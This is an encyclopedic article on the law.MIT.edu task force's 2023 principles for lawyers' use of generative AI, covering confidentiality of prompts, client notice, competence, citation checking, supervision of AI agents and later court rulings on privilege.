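# Dazza Greenwood and the law.MIT.edu Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law

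## Why the task force was formed and how it wrote its principles

The Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law was a group of lawyers and academics who in 2023 drafted seven principles for lawyers using tools such as ChatGPT. It met through law.MIT.edu, a research effort at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its chair was Dazza Greenwood, a technology consultant who had trained as a lawyer. The group had no power over lawyers' licences. Its main text, Version 0.2 of June 2, 2023, applied American lawyers' existing duties to software on which the profession's official bodies had so far given almost no guidance. The State Bar of California later based its own guidance partly on that draft.

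Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content on request. For lawyers in early 2023 this meant large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write plausible prose on nearly any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Burns (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI*, credits the release with setting off a wave of regulatory drafts, courses and task forces. According to Northeastern Law Magazine's *Redrawing the Legal Landscape*, the global law firm Allen & Overy began working with OpenAI in November 2022 on Harvey, a generative tool for legal work, and announced a formal partnership in February 2023. In March, Katz and three colleagues published the paper *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which Linna presented to an audience of judges in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence for Law*.

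In February 2024, Greenwood said on a podcast from EY, the accounting and consulting firm, that older software could run a standard click-through contract but could not apply a legal rule to a messy set of facts unless a programmer had foreseen them. The new generative AI models could at least attempt it. They also hallucinated, producing plausible but false output, such as a citation to a case that does not exist.

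### Who writes the rules for lawyers

Each US state licenses its own lawyers and has its own binding ethics rules, called rules of professional conduct. A lawyer who breaks them can be sanctioned or lose the licence to practise. The state's highest court normally adopts the rules, and a state bar or disciplinary office investigates complaints. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national organisation, publishes Model Rules that most states copy with changes, but these aren't binding until a state adopts them.

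Many of the rules come with official explanatory text, called comments. Comment 8 to the ABA's rule on competence already told lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Most states had adopted it by April 2023, according to the Law Society of Western Australia's *Lawyers’ Ethics and the use of Artificial intelligence in Legal Services* (2023). Lawyers who opened ChatGPT that winter still had duties of competence and confidentiality, but no one in authority was willing to explain how those duties applied to a chatbot.

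### Greenwood and law.MIT.edu

MIT has no law school. Greenwood said on the EY podcast that this was deliberate, and that the institute had turned down every chance to acquire one over the decades. The team at law.MIT.edu works on computational law, which treats legal rules and legal work as things that computers can process. Greenwood used to call this approach legal engineering. The site hosts the *MIT Computational Law Report*, and its team also teaches. *2024 MIT IAP ComputationalLaw* (2024), the programme for a free online workshop that January, lists talks on copyright, mediation and standard contract clauses for AI.

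Before studying law, Greenwood worked on political campaigns and as a legislative aide in the late 1980s and early 1990s, scripting whatever he could. He grew tired of asking lawyers what the law allowed and getting different answers. He then earned a law degree at Suffolk University and worked for several years as in-house counsel. He left partly because he was frustrated that engineers had proper version control while five lawyers on a conference call could spend twenty minutes working out which Microsoft Word file they were in. Since about 1999 he has run CIVICS.com, a consultancy advising on technology in heavily regulated settings. At MIT he was a researcher at the Media Lab and, according to Digital Hollywood's *Dazza Greenwood*, a lecturer at Connection Science and executive director of law.MIT.edu.

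He also had a commercial interest in the subject. Over some months he taught several thousand EY employees to write better prompts (the text and documents a user gives a model with a request). Neither he nor his host mentioned a fee on EY's podcast, but Greenwood earns his living by consulting. The host, Jeff Saviano, was an innovation leader at EY and also a member of the task force. Much of what follows about the group's motives comes from this friendly conversation between two members. Their account is still useful, and most of the seven principles restrain the use of AI rather than promote it, but these interests are relevant to the assumption from which the group began.

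### The gap, and the assumption behind the work

The task force assumed that lawyers should use generative AI and become good at it. Greenwood said on the podcast that this was controversial at the time, because quite a few people thought the technology was wholly unfit for law. eDiscovery Today's *MIT Task Force Proposes Principles for Generative AI in Legal* (2023) quotes a milder statement from the task force, that generative AI is powerfully useful and "requires some informed caution". The law firm Baker Botts, in its short note *MIT’s Task Force on the Responsible Use of Generative AI issues principles*, saw the same balance as key to the effort, since the group set out responsibilities while trying not to discourage use.

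Greenwood convened the task force because he could not find practical guidance for lawyers on using generative AI. When he tried out the models, he could see that confidentiality and fiduciary duties would come up, so he searched for what the ABA and the state bars had said. He found "a great nothingness". Plenty had been written on AI ethics in general, but it covered broad values such as transparency and seemed to him too abstract to help a practising lawyer.

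The dates support Greenwood's account. The Boston Bar Association's *GenAI Is Not a Legal Tool* cites California's guidance of November 16, 2023, and Florida's of January 19, 2024, as examples of early state guidance. The New York State Bar Association named the members of its AI task force in July 2023, and the ABA's president, Mary Smith, set up another, which the American Bar Association (2024) described in spring 2024. All of this came after Version 0.2. Greenwood's remark that the ABA was "sound asleep" is unkind, but a lawyer looking for official help in the spring of 2023 would have found very little.

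### How the group worked, and the seven principles

The members listed the duties that existing rules placed on lawyers, then asked what each one required of someone using generative AI. Greenwood called this method a crosswalk. He liked it because such duties are fairly objective. Lawyers have been disciplined for breaking them, so there is past experience of what violates them. The method also suited a group that had no authority to create obligations and could only remind lawyers of existing ones.

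The task force then gave two examples for each principle, one of conduct that breaches the duty and one of conduct that meets it. Greenwood credited the idea to Saviano and called it a "masterstroke", because it also helped the members organise their thinking. The Legal Tech Lab's *MIT's Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law* includes the examples for confidentiality. A lawyer breaches the duty by putting client secrets into a service whose terms let the provider train its models on them, and can meet it by adequately anonymising the material first.

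In Version 0.2 the task force asked lawyers to observe these duties:

1. **Confidentiality.** Keep the client's information secret whenever using AI, including from the company that runs the model.
2. **Fiduciary care.** A fiduciary is someone whom the law obliges to act for another's benefit, as a lawyer must for a client. Care means doing the client's work with diligence and prudence, whatever the tool.
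3. **Client notice and consent.** Tell the client about the use of AI and, where necessary, get agreement. In a footnote the task force allowed that consent "may not always be required" and asked readers when it should be.
4. **Competence.** Know how to use AI applications, and understand them.
5. **Fiduciary loyalty.** Put the client's interests ahead of one's own and of other people's.
6. **Regulatory compliance.** Follow the regulations that apply to AI in each place where one practises, and respect the rights of third parties.
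7. **Accountability and supervision.** Keep human oversight over every use of AI and everything it produces.

Greenwood said that "almost all" of these principles rest on existing obligations. The seventh goes furthest beyond its source, because the task force applied to software a duty of supervision that the lawyers' rules apply to people. ACC Docket's *GenAI and the In-house Counsel's Duty of Supervision* summarises the ABA's Model Rule 5.3(b) as requiring a lawyer in charge of a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to keep that person's conduct compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

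Saviano, who reviewed his notes before the podcast, recalled that the group spent most of its debate on three principles: notice and consent, competence, and supervision. This is about what one would expect, since the duty of confidentiality extends to chatbots fairly easily, but no older rule settles whether a client must be told about software or whether a lawyer can supervise it.

A crosswalk also depends on which duties its makers include. The task force's stated purpose began with "factual accuracy, accurate sources, valid legal reasoning", but none of the principles is named after these, so a lawyer has to look for them under care, competence or accountability. The list also doesn't name candor to the tribunal, the duty not to mislead a court about facts or law.

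### When the work began

Published accounts give no founding date for the task force, and the people closest to it have told three stories about its origin.

The task force probably began its work before *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers gave a New York federal court citations invented by ChatGPT, became national news in the last days of May 2023. The judge sanctioned the lawyers on June 22. Version 0.2 of the principles is dated June 2, and The Legal Tech Lab describes it as the second iteration. If *Mata* had started the work, the group would have had to convene, write a first version and revise it in roughly a week. In the best-known account of the task force's origin, published in the fall issue of the magazine of the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), Mack and Greenwood (2023) said that events like *Mata* had prompted the initiative. The case may well have sped up the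 second draft, and it surely made editors keener to write about the task force's work.

On the EY podcast, Greenwood said the task force was formed because of the lack of guidance and didn't mention *Mata*, although he co-wrote the ILTA article. When he defended the seventh principle, he dated the version that contained it to "I guess like April of last year", meaning 2023. He may have been thinking of the first version, or he may have misdated the June one. He was certainly talking about the risks by then. According to the notice for his April 19 talk at Berkeley's law school, *Generative AI for Law and Legal Processes*, he would discuss the technology's limits and due diligence in using it, with law.MIT.edu's AI page as background reading. The notice didn't mention a task force.

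In *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, Ma and Nay (2024) trace the principles more specifically to an "exploratory brainstorm" at a Stanford workshop. It was hosted by CodeX, a legal informatics centre run jointly by the university's law school and computer science department. The agenda in CodeX's *Generative AI Workshop* (2023) describes an invitation-only day on April 14, with risk management and AI auditing among its themes. Megan Ma was well placed to know, since she held posts both at CodeX and, as the Federalist Society's *Megan Ma* notes, at the *MIT Computational Law Report*. If she and Nay are right, a version from April would have been written within about two weeks of the workshop, which is quick but possible for a list of seven lines.

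Their account and Greenwood's are broadly consistent. The group most likely formed in the spring of 2023, around the time of the Stanford workshop, because its members saw a need that the bar associations had not met. *Mata* came afterward and became the example people remembered.

The task force's full membership is unclear, and only Greenwood and Saviano are certain members. Olga Mack, a legal-software executive, may have been a third, since the ILTA article says "We've crafted guiding principles", but Greenwood could have been using "we" without including her. Ma and Nay describe the members only as legal practitioners and academics. On the podcast, Saviano promised to get to the other members but never did. *MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law* (2023), a blog post, welcomed the draft but urged the group to bring in more practising lawyers and to coordinate with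 the ABA.

### The call for feedback and the plans for Version 0.3

When the task force released Version 0.2, its members wrote that they were publishing it "in an open and iterative spirit" and did not think it complete or perfect. The legal press did not cover it until two months later, when Legaltech News published a report on August 3 that the legal news site Above the Law passed on. On August 16 the group held an open forum on Zoom, and anyone could get an invitation by filling in a feedback form. According to the ILTA article, the drafts were available under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a text, and the task force had shared them with the ABA.

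In August, eDiscovery Today reported that the group was expanding into a joint task force of law.MIT.edu and CodeX. Around the same time, Version 0.3 was in development and open to public comment, according to The Legal Tech Lab. For that version, the task force wanted to hear from a wider range of practising lawyers and some people outside the United States, which would have answered part of the blogger's complaint. It also wanted to learn how lawyers were actually using generative AI, to predict where new uses would appear.

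It is unclear how far either plan got. In January 2024 Ma, an officer of CodeX, and Nay still referred to the "MIT Task Force" and described their collaboration with law.MIT.edu as being in its "next phase". They hoped to study whether software agents could help check that lawyers' use of AI complied with state bar rules. A few weeks later Greenwood, the chair, mentioned a point about confidentiality that he would add "if we revisit this in a future version", which suggests that a new version was not nearly done. There is no record of a published Version 0.3 or of a joint text with CodeX, and Version 0.2 is the last set of principles the group is known to have issued.

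## What a lawyer may put into a prompt and what to tell the client

Confidentiality is the first principle in Version 0.2 and the first to come up in practice, because a lawyer has to decide what to type before the model responds. The lawyer then has to decide whether to tell the client, a question the task force argued about for longer.

### How a prompt discloses client information

A prompt typed into a commercial chatbot goes to the provider's computers, and the provider's terms of service govern what happens to it there. In the task force's examples for principle 1, sharing a client's secrets is a breach if those terms let the provider train on prompts or pass them to third parties. The task force wrote that, instead of anonymising the information, a lawyer could "possibly" rely on contractual and other safeguards, including client consent. The word "possibly" suggests that the members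 trusted these safeguards less than they trusted anonymising.

Perlman, in *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI*, points to Model Rule 1.6(c), which since 2012 has required lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised disclosure but does not demand perfect secrecy. The rule already applies when lawyers use Gmail, Dropbox or Westlaw, and Perlman, a law school dean who helped the ABA update its rules for new technology, thinks chatbots raise much the same problem. ChatGPT's consumer version differed because its terms allowed the company to review prompts and train on them. The D.C. Bar's *Attorneys’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Client Matters* advises lawyers to ask whether a product will save what they enter and whether their use will affect its answers to people outside the firm. If either answer is yes, the lawyer should negotiate better terms, find another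 product or enter nothing confidential.

Uploading a client's document passes the client's information to a third party, on that party's terms, before any model is trained on it. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, Fields, an English barrister who builds AI tools, concedes that a model will probably never reproduce one document among the billions used to train it. But Fields rejects the argument that uploading is harmless because software turns the text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Researchers at Cornell have recovered names, dates and financial details from the embeddings of corporate emails and medical records.

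### Where each safeguard fails

Anonymising a prompt takes little effort and works with any chatbot, but it fails when the facts identify the client. If a lawyer deletes a hospital's name but mentions the helicopter crash on its roof, anyone who reads the local paper can identify the hospital. The lawyer then has to delete facts as well, which leaves the model with less information. That loss matters little for a general question about limitation periods, but a great deal when the task is to analyse a particular document.

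A contract with the provider lets a lawyer leave the client's facts in a prompt. Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege*, says that a "closed" tool has to be closed legally as well as technically: the provider must promise to keep inputs confidential and not train on them, and the organisation must strictly control access. Perlman thought that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, probably satisfied the duty, although he noted that its terms let authorised employees and outside contractors bound to confidentiality view stored prompts. Fields would ask whether the provider reserves any right to let a human see the data, and the same terms fail that test. Perlman's view fits "reasonable efforts" better, since the rule has never required that a vendor's staff be unable to open a file. Still, a lawyer can't rely on the "enterprise" label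 alone, and a privacy setting is not the same as a contract. As Perlman described ChatGPT's temporary chats, the company kept prompts out of training, but it was unclear whether it could review them for other reasons.

Client consent is valid only if the client understands the risk. Under the Model Rules, the lawyer has to explain the material risks and the reasonable alternatives, in more detail for an ordinary client than for an executive at an AI company. Perlman doubted that this was always possible, because many lawyers didn't understand the tools well enough to explain them. Consent can excuse the lawyer for disclosing a secret, but the provider is still an outsider, and a court may consider that when it decides whether the other side can see the material.

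Greenwood proposed the fourth safeguard on the EY podcast in February 2024 as an addition to the task force's text. A firm could run an open-source model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. He mentioned models from the French company Mistral and others with about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He thought they could be "perfectly good for a lot of client work", especially when software looked up relevant documents and added them to the prompt. He saw "no risk" to confidentiality if everything stayed on the premises, but that goes too far. Somebody can break into a firm's server too, and if the firm trains the model on one client's files, as Greenwood suggested, that client's secrets may appear in a colleague's work for another client. The firm also needs people who can maintain the system. Perlman reports that one law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, expected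 its home-made chatbot to cost less than $10,000 a year. A home-made tool can still send prompts to an outside model, so a lawyer has to ask where the model runs.

### What courts have said since 2025

Recent rulings mostly concern privilege, which is narrower than confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client from the other side and the court. A lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality covers nearly all information about the client's matter, whatever its source. A careless prompt can both breach this duty and lose the privilege.

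In the leading American decision, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, the New York federal judge Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner had used Claude to work out his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff held that no privilege applied. Claude was not a lawyer, Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction, and the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect inputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties. If Heppner had typed in things his lawyers told him, he had waived the privilege in those things.

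Heppner was a client acting alone, and Rakoff left room for a different result where a lawyer directs the use. He wrote that Claude might then arguably resemble a professional engaged as the lawyer's agent. But the privacy policy is the same whoever the user is, so the point about confidentiality could still hold when a lawyer directs the use, even if the other two did not. The task force had made the same point almost three years earlier in its example of a breach.

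Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some enterprise services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions. It suggests that companies have their lawyers oversee such use.

A Michigan federal court was more lenient in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, it held that a litigant without a lawyer did not lose protection for litigation material by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons". The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because *Gilbarco* concerned work product, the separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit. The court reasoned that giving such material to an AI platform does not disclose it to an adversary. Privilege is easier to lose, since telling almost any outsider can be enough.

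In Britain, an immigration solicitor did what the task force had warned against. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that he pasted his emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploaded government decision letters for it to summarise. He admitted this during a tribunal hearing about a fake case citation. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal said that this was to "place this information on the internet in the public domain", which breached confidentiality and waived privilege. The judges recommended closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot for summaries. They called the dangerous tools "open source", by which they meant public chatbots. Greenwood's locally run models are open source in the ordinary sense and carry far less of this risk.

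Fields thinks the tribunal said too much. Nobody had argued the point, the judges heard no evidence on the technology, and the remark does not bind higher courts. Copilot also sends documents to computers outside the firm, so the client's protection comes from Microsoft's contract, which the tribunal did not examine. Fields is right that pasting text into a chatbot does not publish it in any normal sense. But that gives lawyers little help in deciding what to type, because he would also keep client secrets out of the free public chatbots.

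Some courts now restrict what lawyers may upload to AI tools, even when the documents are not confidential. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, reports that a Kansas federal judge barred both sides from uploading any material exchanged in that case to public AI tools. The judge reasoned that a document is practically impossible to retrieve once a public model has absorbed it. The order applies only to that lawsuit. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells closed tools to lawyers, but he does not overstate the order's scope.

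### Why the task force argued about telling the client

Under Principle 3, a lawyer who has found a safe tool must still consider whether the client should know about it. Greenwood said on the podcast that a fiduciary owes the client candor, which means telling the client everything relevant unless there is a specific reason not to. (Candor to the tribunal is a separate duty, owed to the court.) No lawyer does this literally, and few clients would want it, since they hire lawyers partly to avoid following every step. Greenwood's examples of the two extremes were an offer to settle the case, which a lawyer must pass on, and a new configuration menu in some document software, which the lawyer need not mention.

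The members could not agree where generative AI belonged between these two. Saviano remembered this as probably their most heated debate. They settled on a test in the form of an example: a lawyer breaches the duty if the client would be surprised by how the lawyer used generative AI in the case and would object to it.

Both parts have to be true. A client who hates AI but assumes that every law firm uses it would not be surprised, so on this wording the lawyer can stay silent. Saviano called this a minimum standard. He preferred to tell clients "more often than not" while the technology was new. He meant telling them about the lawyer's own use of a generative tool on their matter, not about every program a developer had written with AI's help. Greenwood said this was completely reasonable. Saviano also recalled the group agreeing that a lawyer who ordinarily told a client about technology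 should probably mention AI too.

The principle's text is stricter than the test. It applies to "all usage of AI applications", and the asterisk relaxes only the consent requirement, so read literally, a lawyer must notify the client every time. The asterisk refers readers to "existing best practices" to learn when consent is needed, but Greenwood had found hardly any for generative AI.

He also pointed out that the result of the test changes over time. In January 2023, he said, clients might have been very surprised to learn that their lawyer used generative AI, and by January 2025 they might be surprised if the lawyer didn't. Perlman expects a similar change under Model Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to consult clients about the means they use. He thought the rule arguably covered generative AI and advised lawyers to discuss any use beyond simple autocomplete with clients, but he expected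 the duty to fade as the tools became ordinary. Clients are getting used to AI. Rakoff cited an estimate that more than half of American households had adopted it in some form, but clients don't learn how their lawyers use AI by using a chatbot at home.

### Guessing what the client would say

A serious weakness of the test is that the lawyer has to guess, and benefits from guessing that the work can go ahead without telling the client. A client who never hears about the use of AI cannot object to it, so wrong guesses rarely come to light and the lawyer has little chance to learn from them.

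The ABA later chose a somewhat firmer test. In a passage of its opinion quoted by Briefpoint, a legal software company, the test is whether using the tool would violate the "reasonable expectations" of a client who hired the lawyer for a particular skill and judgment. A disciplinary panel can assess what is reasonable without knowing what that client thought, though the lawyer still makes the first assessment alone.

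Asking the client at the outset removes most of the guesswork. The Illinois ARDC, the agency that disciplines that state's lawyers, offers a sample notice that firms can adapt. It lets clients opt out of AI on their active matters, even when the firm enters no identifying or confidential information, and requires the firm to get consent before using AI to process confidential material. The agency leaves lawyers to judge how much each client needs to know. Clients may not read a notice buried in an engagement letter, but it still gives them a chance to object.

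Lawyers may also find it harder to keep their use of AI from clients. In *Morgan v. V2X*, which Smith also describes, a Colorado federal judge held that a self-represented litigant could not treat the name of an AI tool as protected work product when the other side's confidential data might be going into it. If courts apply the same rule to law firms, some clients will learn from their opponents that their lawyers use AI.

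### An illustration: the settlement letter

In this invented case, a nurse is suing the small-town clinic that fired her. The clinic's lawyer sends a six-page letter offering $90,000, and her lawyer wants to use a free public chatbot to shorten it to one page.

Attorney-client privilege probably doesn't cover the letter, because it came from the other side, but the duty of confidentiality does. Uploading it to a chatbot whose terms allow training on prompts would match the task force's example of a breach. Deleting the nurse's name won't help much, because the town, her specialty and the date she lost her job identify her, and removing the facts and figures would leave little to summarise. The lawyer may also want to add that she would accept $70,000, so that the summary can compare the two sums. That would reveal a privileged conversation, and Rakoff's reasoning suggests it could waive the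 privilege. The nurse could consent to all this, but only after hearing that the provider may keep the letter and that her lawyer could read its six pages instead of using the chatbot. The sensible choice is a tool whose contract forbids training and disclosure, or a model on the firm's own machines.

The lawyer must tell the client about the offer in any event, but still has to decide whether to mention the AI. In 2026 it is uncertain whether its use would surprise her, and whether she would object may depend on something the lawyer hasn't thought of, such as a paragraph about her medical leave. Greenwood and Saviano's test allows the lawyer to say nothing if confident either that she wouldn't be surprised or that she wouldn't object. Saviano would prefer to tell her, which here takes one sentence in the email that the lawyer has to write anyway, with the full letter attached. If she dislikes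 the idea, she can say so before the next document arrives.

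## Competence, checking the output and the duty to the court

A lawyer has to decide how far to trust a model's answer. Version 0.2 covers that decision under competence (principle 4), care (principle 2) and supervision (principle 7), and loyalty (principle 5) can matter too. A lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases lacks competence. One who knows this and still cites a chatbot's cases in a filing without reading them has failed in care, and also in loyalty if they did it to protect their profit on a fixed fee.

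### Whether a competent lawyer has to use AI

Principle 4 is a duty of competence "in the usage and understanding of AI applications". This could mean that lawyers who use AI must understand how it fails, or that every lawyer must learn to use it. Saviano recalled a somewhat contentious debate over a position in between, that a competent lawyer must at least consider whether a generative tool would help the client. The wording of Version 0.2 does not settle which of the three is required.

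In February 2024, Greenwood said on the EY podcast that a lawyer who can't use generative AI competently is not even "minimally competent" to practise. Saviano agreed, but remarked that Greenwood hadn't been so bold six months earlier. The standard concerns ability, so a lawyer could meet it and still draft a particular will by hand.

He argued that the tools had been widely available for more than a year and had improved quickly. They did very well on the bar exam, and he cited a new paper, "Better Call GPT", as evidence that they could perform some of the tasks of legal practice. Used properly, he said, they made legal work faster, cheaper and better. Since everyone else was using them, he concluded, a lawyer who couldn't was behind the profession and therefore not competent.

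The last step depends on how many lawyers were using AI. Later in the same conversation, Greenwood called uptake among lawyers "still somewhat novel", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone else was using it.

### What "Better Call GPT" measured

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) compared six models with junior lawyers and with the outsourced reviewers whom companies hire for routine contract review. The researchers all worked for Onit, a legal software company. They used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, with the names changed. Each reviewer, human or model, received some background on the deal and a checklist of standards, and had to decide whether the contract met each standard and find the relevant clause. The answer key was the majority view of senior lawyers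 who did the same exercise.

They scored accuracy with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged issues that are real) and recall (the share of real issues that the reviewer flags). The F-score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, and a perfect reviewer scores 1.

| Reviewer | Finding issues (F-score) | Locating the clause (F-score) | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
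|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.7 | $0.03 |

The best GPT-4 model did about as well as the human reviewers at finding issues. It found 91% of them, compared with 85% for the junior lawyers, but about one in six of the issues it flagged was wrong, compared with one in eight for the juniors. The test used only ten contracts, so a gap of 0.01 in overall score is too small to rank anyone. The answer key was also somewhat uncertain, because the senior lawyers behind it agreed with one another less than the juniors or the outsourced reviewers did.

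The paper's most striking figures come from its less accurate models. PaLM 2, which worked 77 times faster than a junior lawyer, was the worst at locating clauses. The advertised cost reduction of 99.97% is based on the Claude models' price of two cents. The GPT-4 model that matched the juniors was still impressive, at about twelve times faster and 99.7% cheaper. Setting up and testing the prompts took an average of 16 hours, longer than a junior would need to review all ten contracts. Martin and colleagues reply that training a junior for the task takes about as long, so the saving depends on volume either way.

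Greenwood admitted on the podcast that the method was not airtight and the sample could have been bigger. The study also covered only one kind of task, which is a more serious problem for his argument. Checking a contract against a list is unlike arguing a motion or advising a frightened client, and the researchers wrote that they hadn't tested enough of a junior lawyer's work for a full comparison. The study is now dated. The same group moved on to legal bills in *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), and *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 newer models on 41 categories of contract risk. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a lawyer can no longer dismiss Greenwood's claim by saying the tools are poor.

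### Objections to the competence claim

The professional rules support Greenwood's argument less than the technology does. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) quotes the competence rule as requiring the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the matter. A lawyer can meet that standard without a chatbot. New York's comment on technology refers to "technology the lawyer uses", which is narrower than the ABA's "relevant technology" and arguably doesn't cover a New York lawyer who never uses AI. The task force's method relied on past discipline, but on the podcast Greenwood named no lawyer whom a bar had disciplined for not using AI.

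Others were more careful. Perlman wrote that competence "may eventually require" lawyers to use generative AI. Salter, in *AI The Ethical Obligations of Lawyers*, thinks lawyers need not use it in every part of their practice, but can't ignore it and should use it where it benefits the client. Conley (2025) derives a test of "informed decision-making" from the official guidance. The lawyer must know enough about a tool's risks and benefits to judge that using it for a particular task is in the client's best interest, and must then keep thinking independently and verify the output. A disciplinary panel could apply this test fairly easily by asking what the lawyer knew about the tool and what they did with its answer.

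Some judges have since moved towards Greenwood's position. In a lecture that the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) published in August, a judge argued that lawyers and judges had "no choice" but to adopt AI, while accepting that Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales might differ on some points. The judge cited efficiency, cost and speed, which are good reasons for a firm to adopt AI but don't make a slow, careful lawyer incompetent. Greenwood was right in 2024 that lawyers needed to understand these tools, but neither the rules nor the evidence yet supported his claim that they had to be able to use them. His case is stronger now, particularly for bulk contract review, where a client could fairly object to paying for the slower method.

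### Why the lawyer has to check every citation

Checking only a sample of a tool's work is risky even if the tool is generally reliable. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model drafts a brief with ten citations, each might be independently 95% likely to be sound, meaning that the case exists and supports the point. The chance that all ten are sound is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one bad citation. Even at 99% reliability, that chance is nearly 10%.

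Checking a sample doesn't help much, because if one of the ten citations is bad, a lawyer who checks three at random will miss it seven times out of ten. Each citation needs checking. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that is weak in an area of law may invent several cases at once. Briefs with errors would then be rarer than the calculation suggests, but each would contain more of them. A legal database will show whether a case exists, but the lawyer still has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument.

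### Supervising a tool or an agent

Principle 7 requires "human oversight over all usage and outputs of AI applications". On the podcast, Greenwood said that a duty of supervision fits some uses of AI better than others. If the lawyer uses the system as a tool, the duty of competence already covers it, since a lawyer has to make sure that any tool works and keeps information confidential. The more the system runs without a person reviewing and approving each step, the more it resembles an agent, and the better supervision fits. He was slightly uncomfortable applying the word "supervision" to software and thought a similar duty under another name might be better.

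The distinction is one of degree, and the same model can be used either way. A lawyer who asks for a paragraph and edits it is using a tool. If the model sorts incoming documents overnight, drafts replies and sends the routine ones, the lawyer is doing something closer to managing a junior. Greenwood gave no threshold, but the difference affects what the lawyer must do. Reading the output is enough for the paragraph, but the lawyer has to set limits on the overnight system beforehand, because it will have sent the routine replies by morning.

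Greenwood didn't regret including supervision, even though California's drafters had treated AI as a tool and left that duty out. He pointed out that the principle begins with accountability, which he meant literally, as when a senior lawyer signs off on an associate's work. Saviano had heard from lawyers who valued the principle as a simple reminder that they answer for any technology they use. The D.C. Bar also looked to supervision, listing its rule on nonlawyer assistants among those relevant to generative AI. Lawrence (2025), in a student note at Georgetown, shares Greenwood's unease about attributing agency to software and examines which conduct rules fit programs that only appear to reason.

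A lawyer's signature may mean little when an AI agent has done the work. Legal Futures' *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* asks whether solicitors can be truly accountable for steps they may not know an agent has taken. The National Law Review recommends that firms define what an agent may do, keep a record of its decisions and require human approval for anything consequential. The approval has to come before the agent acts, because some acts can't be undone. American commercial law lets users reverse some mistaken automated transactions, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains, but a lawyer can't undo a judge's reading of a brief by withdrawing it.

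### Proposals for oversight

In their fall 2023 ILTA article, Mack and Greenwood proposed that firms set detailed, day-to-day measures of success for their AI systems, track performance with analytics that change as the systems do, and collect feedback from staff at all levels, from senior attorneys to paralegals. They also wanted lawyers to understand each tool's data and biases, and they wanted software that could explain its suggestions in plain language. They gave no numbers and didn't say who should do the work. The measures are still useful if a firm makes them concrete, for instance by recording how many of a research tool's citations prove accurate when checked. The explanations are riskier, because a model can produce an equally fluent explanation for a false answer.

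Ma and Nay suggested that software could do part of the monitoring and alert a lawyer when to step in. They compared this to the alarms that tell the driver of a self-driving car to take the wheel. They called their demonstration, reproduced in Norm Ai's *A Supervisory AI Agents Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2025), a simple illustration. It used a chatbot that answered regulatory questions. One supervising agent sent questions outside the chatbot's subject to a human lawyer, along with the chatbot's answers. Others ended the conversation if they detected an attack or personal data. None of the agents checked whether an answer within the subject was true, so an invented case on the right topic would have passed.

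Greenwood's more recent work is about agents. Pollins, in *Without Limitation*, describes an April 2026 conversation about Interlateral, a shared workspace that Greenwood was building for people and their agents. Its design principle is that "a person is always at the wheel", with agents as an extension of the person's thinking. Greenwood thinks no one has yet solved the problem of knowing whose agent did what and holding that person accountable. His own practice shows the difficulty, because he runs three models that read one another's output and type directly into one another's terminals, and he can hardly approve every step.

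He also wants AI providers to agree by contract to act as the customer's agent for a few narrow purposes, partly to protect attorney-client privilege. OpenAI's services agreement states the opposite, that the company and its customers "are not legal partners or agents", according to the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Enterprise Contract Stacks, Confidentiality, and Kovel*. Keeping a person in control and treating the provider as an agent both keep a human or a company answerable for what the software does.

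*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents a method for evaluating "observable contractual loyalty" in AI agents. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks an agent to find him a dishwasher. A loyal agent puts Bob's stated interests first and compares machines on objective information. That works for buying a dishwasher, but a litigation agent loyal only to its user might leave out a case that the judge needed to see.

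### The duty to the court

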